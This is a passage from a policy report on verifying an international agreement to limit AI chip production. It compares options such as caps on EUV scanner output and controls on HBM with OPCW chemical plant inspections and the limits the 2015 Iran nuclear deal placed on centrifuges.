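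A hidden data centre of that size would also be hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10,000 H100-equivalents but may miss smaller ones. Filling a data centre of that size with Rubins would take about 390 wafers, roughly 1% of one month's phone production. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking new chips works even when a violation needs very few, because inspectors follow each chip from the factory. But inspectors would have to recognise every accelerator wafer, which a large exempt sector makes much harder.

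### Exempting consumer chips

The best argument for an exemption is that ordinary phone chips aren't the problem and are easy to recognise. A factory hiding accelerators among them would have to keep several sets of false records consistent and its staff quiet. Governments would also find it far easier to sign an agreement that didn't reduce the supply of phones.

Whether that is enough depends on the purpose of the agreement. If governments want to slow the growth of AI computing power, a hidden excess of 1% or 2% over the cap makes little difference. If they want no unmonitored AI chips at all, random sampling isn't enough, because it would probably miss a single lot. MIRI's purpose is closer to the second. Writing about existing chips, Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

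### Capping everything the scanners print

A cap on all EUV output avoids the question of what counts as an AI chip. Inspectors only have to count passes or wafers, and a factory gains nothing by labeling an accelerator as a phone chip. The cap would also prevent a country from building up capacity by claiming it is for phones. The strictest version is a complete stop. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes shutting down chip factories among its options, and suggests confirming the shutdown with satellite images and electricity monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten consider halting production feasible as a last resort because there are so few factories, but they don't assess the commercial or political obstacles.

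However, a total cap doesn't control who gets the wafers. In the earlier illustration, to guarantee that accelerator production never used more than 100,000 scanner-hours, negotiators would have to cut the total from 400,000 to 100,000. AI firms would probably outbid phone makers for much of what remained. A total cap is therefore much better suited to freezing capacity, or to an emergency, than to holding AI production at a chosen level while phone production continues.

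Scher and colleagues' narrower fallback is to ban new AI chips if tracking them proves impossible. They acknowledge that inspectors would still have to check that factories made only non-AI chips. Inspectors would therefore need to be able to recognise AI chips, even though they would no longer have to count them.

### Controlling HBM and packaging instead

Controls on HBM and advanced packaging would barely affect phone-chip production, since phone processors normally use neither. The controls would also apply to very few companies. *Artificial Intelligence* scores HBM at 4,174 and advanced packaging at 8,100 on a standard index of market concentration, where 10,000 means a monopoly. Inspectors could count memory stacks and finished packages without learning much about the circuits in either. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with HBM, processor dies and the later production steps, along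 with key inputs such as EUV scanners.

These controls would work best against today's leading accelerators, and they could start sooner than a system for inspecting every phone wafer. But they wouldn't stop a country from stockpiling processor dies, and they would give designers more reason to do without HBM, as Huawei apparently has. Memory makers can also switch capacity between HBM and ordinary memory, so inspectors would face the same problem of shared production lines in memory factories.

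## How inspectors check chemical and nuclear plants that could change product

No treaty has ever required inspectors to pick out accelerator wafers in a phone-chip factory, but inspectors have done comparable work in two other industries. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets companies run ordinary chemical plants that could switch to making nerve agents. The 2015 nuclear deal let Iran run centrifuges that could have made material for a bomb.

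### Plants that make a different chemical every few weeks

Many medicines, dyes and pesticides are made in multipurpose batch plants. Workers load ingredients into a stirred tank, heat them until they react, and send the result through filters and dryers. To switch products, they clean the equipment, reconnect some of the pipes and load a new recipe. The switch usually takes days or a few weeks.

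Some pesticides are close chemical relatives of nerve agents, so a plant that makes them already has much of the equipment needed to make a nerve agent. It would still need corrosion-resistant tanks and ventilation that protects workers from lethal exposure. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention's inspections, visits such plants even when they have never handled a weapons chemical. The OPCW explains that the layout and complexity of their processes could allow an owner to convert them to weapons production.

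The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and has 193 member states. It bans making or using any toxic chemical to harm people, even if the chemical isn't on the treaty's lists. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a frog toxin that the treaty doesn't list. The OPCW's head replied in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that this use would still make it a chemical weapon.

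A ban based on purpose doesn't specify what inspectors should look for, so the treaty also lists chemicals in three schedules. OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) gives the criteria for each. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as the nerve agents sarin and VX. Schedule 2 chemicals have some legitimate uses but no large market. One of them, thiodiglycol, is used to make both inks and mustard gas. Companies make Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk, including phosgene, which was a poison gas in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics.

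Most plants that could make weapons handle none of these chemicals, so the treaty has a fourth category, "other chemical production facilities". The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets the thresholds. A country must declare a site that made more than 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals in the previous year. It must also declare a site where any plant made more than 30 tonnes of a single chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, elements common in nerve agents and mustard gas. Inspectors may visit the second kind of site only if a plant there made more than 200 tonnes of such a chemical. The inspection threshold for Schedule 2 chemicals is between 10 kilograms and 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical, according to India's national authority for the convention, NACWC.

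The 2024 figures in the table are from the OPCW's annual report (2025), and the minimum notice for each type of site is from NACWC.

| | Declared | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share inspected | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 24 hours |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 48 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 120 hours |
| Other plants | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 120 hours |

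At this rate, plants in the last row would be inspected once every 32 years on average. If every plant were equally likely to be inspected, one that secretly made nerve agents for ten years would have a 27% chance of being inspected in that time. The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year before the pandemic, about 80 a year in 2020 and 2021, and 200 in 2024. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) called for a return to 241.

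### How the OPCW chooses sites

When inspections of these other plants began in 2000, the OPCW drew a country first, with equal chances for all, and then a site within it. A plant in a country with little industry was therefore much more likely to get a visit than one in a country with hundreds. Gulay and Forman (2015), in *Data Analytics and the CWC*, describe the method that replaced this in 2012, after an intermediate version. A computer gives each site a relevance score:

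A15 = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

N is the number of plants on the site, M reflects how much they make, and G reflects the type of product. P depends on whether the site makes phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine chemicals, and A depends on whether inspectors have already visited. Other things being equal, a site with four plants scores eight times as high as a site with one.

The OPCW then sorts each country's uninspected sites into three equal groups by score and draws at random from each. In 2015 it reserved 20% of visits for sites it had inspected before. Of the rest, 85% went to the top group, 10% to the middle and 5% to the bottom.

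This method steers inspectors towards the plants that matter more. According to OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023), the highest-scoring sites were 22% of the total but received 40% of the inspections planned for 2022. But within each group, the score made almost no difference. In the top group, low-scoring sites made up 14% of the sites and got 25% of the inspections.

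Part of the reason is probably a limit on how many inspections one country can receive. For Schedule 3 sites and other plants together, the yearly maximum is 20 or three plus 5% of the country's declared sites, whichever is lower. A country with 1,000 sites can therefore receive at most 20 inspections a year, enough to cover 2% of its sites, and the OPCW sends the surplus inspections elsewhere. A similar limit would make no sense for EUV scanners, since most of them are in a few countries.

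### What inspectors may see and sample

At an ordinary plant, inspectors mainly check that nobody is making a Schedule 1 chemical. They have 24 hours on site unless the country agrees to more. The plant first briefs them on what it makes and how. Under OPCW's guidelines, the briefing covers whether the equipment is dedicated or multipurpose, whether it runs in batches, and what the tanks are made of. A costly corrosion-resistant alloy in a plant whose products don't need it would be a reason to ask questions.

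The inspectors then compare the equipment with the declared products. They can read the plant's records only if they and the host country agree that this would help. They may take samples and test them on site for listed chemicals that the country hasn't declared. If a result is unclear, they can send a sample to an outside laboratory, but only with the country's consent.

The test usually combines a gas chromatograph, which separates the chemicals in the sample, with a mass spectrometer, which breaks up their molecules and weighs the fragments. The pattern of fragments identifies the chemical. To protect company secrets, inspectors can set the software to report only matches with a library of relevant chemicals, so they can check a sample for sarin without learning the ingredients of an unreleased medicine. The host can also cover equipment, put papers away and switch off screens, as long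 as it makes a reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors another way.

These protections have legal force. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, the treaty's annex on confidential information is as binding as its main articles. The OPCW takes secrecy seriously enough that its annual report still refers to one country that destroyed its chemical weapons only as "a State Party", because that country asked for its name to be withheld.

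An instrument that can identify only known agents could miss a new one. Novichok nerve agents weren't on any schedule when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018, and member states agreed to add them only in late 2019. A chip treaty that identified accelerators by their HBM could similarly miss a new accelerator that didn't use it.

### Criticism of the checks on multipurpose plants

In 2008 member states asked for inspections to concentrate on plants more relevant to the convention, and OPCW (2011) cites this request when introducing the current method. But none of the five factors in the score covers whether a plant is multipurpose or runs in batches. Countries don't have to declare this either, so inspectors may not find out until the briefing. The type of product is a partial guide, because a pesticide plant is more likely to be flexible than a plant making one solvent.

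The thresholds also cover mainly large plants, although flexible ones are often small. A factory that makes 20 tonnes of a drug ingredient each year is below both limits and can stay off the list, yet a few tonnes of nerve agent would be a serious arsenal. Member states discussed highly potent drug ingredients in 2024, but the thresholds haven't changed.

Inspectors also rarely take samples. They did so in six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024 and in none in 2021 or 2022. The OPCW recorded no "uncertainties" in 2024, although 11 visits raised issues that needed further attention. With so few samples, the lack of uncertainties mostly shows that the equipment and paperwork looked right during the visits, and most sites had at least five days' notice.

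The OPCW replies that its method targets inspections better without requiring countries to declare more. That matters to governments and companies that already find the system a burden, and some member states have complained about repeat visits to the same plants. This is a fair argument about burden, but it doesn't answer the objection that the score ignores flexibility.

The convention also lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member state, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it. No country has ever requested one. A mistaken accusation would be embarrassing, and the accused country could demand an inspection in return.

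Inspectors have caught less by comparing records than one might hope. Exporting and importing countries both declare their trade in Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, so the two figures should match. For 2023, 567 of the 807 transfers above the declaration threshold showed discrepancies. Most of these probably have innocent explanations, such as shipments that left in one year and arrived in the next, but one diverted shipment would be hard to notice among them. Inspectors who compared HBM deliveries with finished accelerators could face the same problem, although they would have far fewer companies to question.

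A country can hide part of a weapons programme outside the sites it declares, as Syria did. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared chemical weapons, and the OPCW verified their destruction by January 2016. But the government went on using chemical weapons. After it fell in December 2024, the OPCW said more than 100 locations might have been involved in the programme. In January 2026 inspectors went to a military base to examine 75 undeclared cylinders they had known about since August, but Syrian officials told them the cylinders had gone to a scrapyard in December.

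### The limits on Iran's centrifuges

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction. Most reactor fuel needs 3–5%, and a weapon typically needs about 90%. Centrifuges raise the percentage by spinning uranium gas so that the heavier atoms drift outwards. Each machine raises it only slightly, so operators link hundreds into a cascade. The same machines can make weapons material if the operators feed in uranium that is already enriched.

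Under the 2015 deal with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany, Iran could enrich uranium with only 5,060 first-generation centrifuges for ten years. It had installed about 19,000 centrifuges before the deal. For 15 years, it could not enrich uranium above 3.67% or hold more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium gas, which contains about 203 kilograms of uranium. It had previously held around ten tonnes of the gas.

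Negotiators chose these limits to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it abandoned the limits. This doesn't include the time needed to build the bomb. Before the deal, US officials estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months. They wanted at least a year, so that other governments would have time to respond.

The calculation uses separative work, a measure of how much effort the centrifuges must put in. If F kilograms of feed give P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, with uranium-235 shares of f, p and w, then

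work = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)).

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one weapon, or 27.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%. The table assumes that each of the 5,060 centrifuges does 0.8 units of enrichment work a year, and that Iran leaves more uranium-235 in the waste when the feed is richer, from 0.4% in the first two rows to 20% in the last.

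| Starting material | Work needed, units | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium only | 4,700 | 14 months |
| Natural uranium and the permitted stock at 3.67% | 3,900 | 12 months |
| Ample stock at 3.67% | 1,100 | 3 months |
| Ample stock at 20% | 260 | 3 weeks |
| Ample stock at 60% | 60 | 6 days |

Limiting only the centrifuges or only the uranium stock would therefore have achieved little. Iran could have cut its breakout time from a year to three months either by keeping the same centrifuges and stockpiling a little over a tonne of lawful reactor-grade uranium, or by quadrupling the number of centrifuges.

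The IAEA had to know quickly if Iran broke any of these limits. It installed instruments that measured enrichment continuously, put surplus centrifuges under seals and cameras, and could visit the main plant at Natanz every day. It also monitored uranium mines and the workshops that made centrifuge parts, which made a secret plant harder to supply.

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits the following year. It reached 60% enrichment in 2021 and removed many of the IAEA's cameras in 2022. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium at 60%, enough for about nine weapons if enriched further, by the table's method. Israel and the United States then bombed its nuclear sites. UN sanctions returned in September 2025, and the deal was effectively over.

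Inspectors haven't returned to the Iranian nuclear sites bombed in June 2025. Nuclear facilities were also hit in the war that began on 28 February 2026 (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). In November the IAEA still didn't know exactly where an enrichment plant at Isfahan was, or whether it contained nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran had declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA had planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing began. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran's ambassador answered that this blamed the victim instead of the aggressor (PressTV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid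 continued military threats*, 2026).

### How quickly each plant can switch

A scanner can change to an AI accelerator's mask in minutes if the factory already makes both chips, much faster than workers can clean and reconnect a batch chemical plant. An enrichment plant's switching speed falls between the two. Operators may need days or weeks to reconnect the cascades, or they may feed in richer uranium without reconnecting them.

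After a switch, wafers need about three months of further processing and then packaging, whereas a batch chemical plant can finish a nerve agent in days. Five days' notice therefore gives a chemical plant's owner a long time to hide a violation, but diverted wafers would still be on the line after five days unless the owner removed or destroyed them.

Chips also differ from uranium in that a stock of lawful phone wafers brings a country no closer to having accelerators, whereas reactor-grade uranium can be enriched further for a bomb. Stored accelerator wafers would shorten the time a country needs to produce accelerators, so a chip treaty would need to limit those stocks, as the Iran deal limited uranium stocks.

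### What a sample can prove

Chemical and nuclear inspectors can find evidence after the product has gone. In Syria, a sample taken in August 2025, eight months after the government fell, contained a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown products. In January 2023, IAEA inspectors took swabs at Iran's Fordow plant and found particles enriched to 83.7%, above the 60% Iran had declared. Iran said the particles were produced accidentally.

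A scanner keeps no such trace of what it has printed, so inspectors need the wafer, the mask or a finished chip to find out. With a wafer, they can usually tell a phone chip from a large accelerator without a laboratory.

Borderline products such as large gaming processors are harder to classify. A laboratory can identify sarin or measure the percentage of uranium-235, but what counts as an AI chip depends on the treaty's definition. Chemical inspectors have a similar difficulty with ingredients with both civilian and military uses. They detected a Schedule 2 chemical at a Syrian research centre in 2018, and six years later Syria still hadn't explained it well enough for the OPCW to close the matter.

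### How long the illicit product stays useful

Enriched uranium lasts longer than any treaty. Among chemical weapons, poorly made sarin can spoil within weeks or months, while mustard gas can remain dangerous for decades. China and Japan are still destroying chemical weapons that Japanese forces had abandoned by 1945.

AI accelerators normally lose much of their value within several years as better ones appear, so an old violation is less serious than it would be with uranium. But a cap that slowed the arrival of better chips would keep hidden chips competitive for longer. And a government that wanted to complete one prohibited training run might need them for only a few months.

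### How many sites need watching

The biggest advantage of chips is the small number of sites to inspect. More than 5,000 chemical sites in 80 countries are open to inspection, while EUV scanners probably run at around 20 factory sites. The OPCW's industry inspections took 2,223 inspector-days in 2024. The same effort would give each of those 20 sites about 111 inspector-days a year, compared with roughly eight for each visit to an ordinary chemical plant. Keeping inspectors permanently at every site would cost far less than running the factories.

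Chip inspectors would have more to examine at each site, because a single factory can start processing tens of thousands of wafers a month. Packaging and memory plants would add sites. Even so, a chip agreement wouldn't have to leave most plants unvisited for decades.

An undeclared EUV factory would also be much harder to set up than a secret chemical workshop or centrifuge hall, because ASML knows where it delivered each scanner and supplies the parts that keep it running. This doesn't apply to accelerators made without EUV, such as Huawei's.
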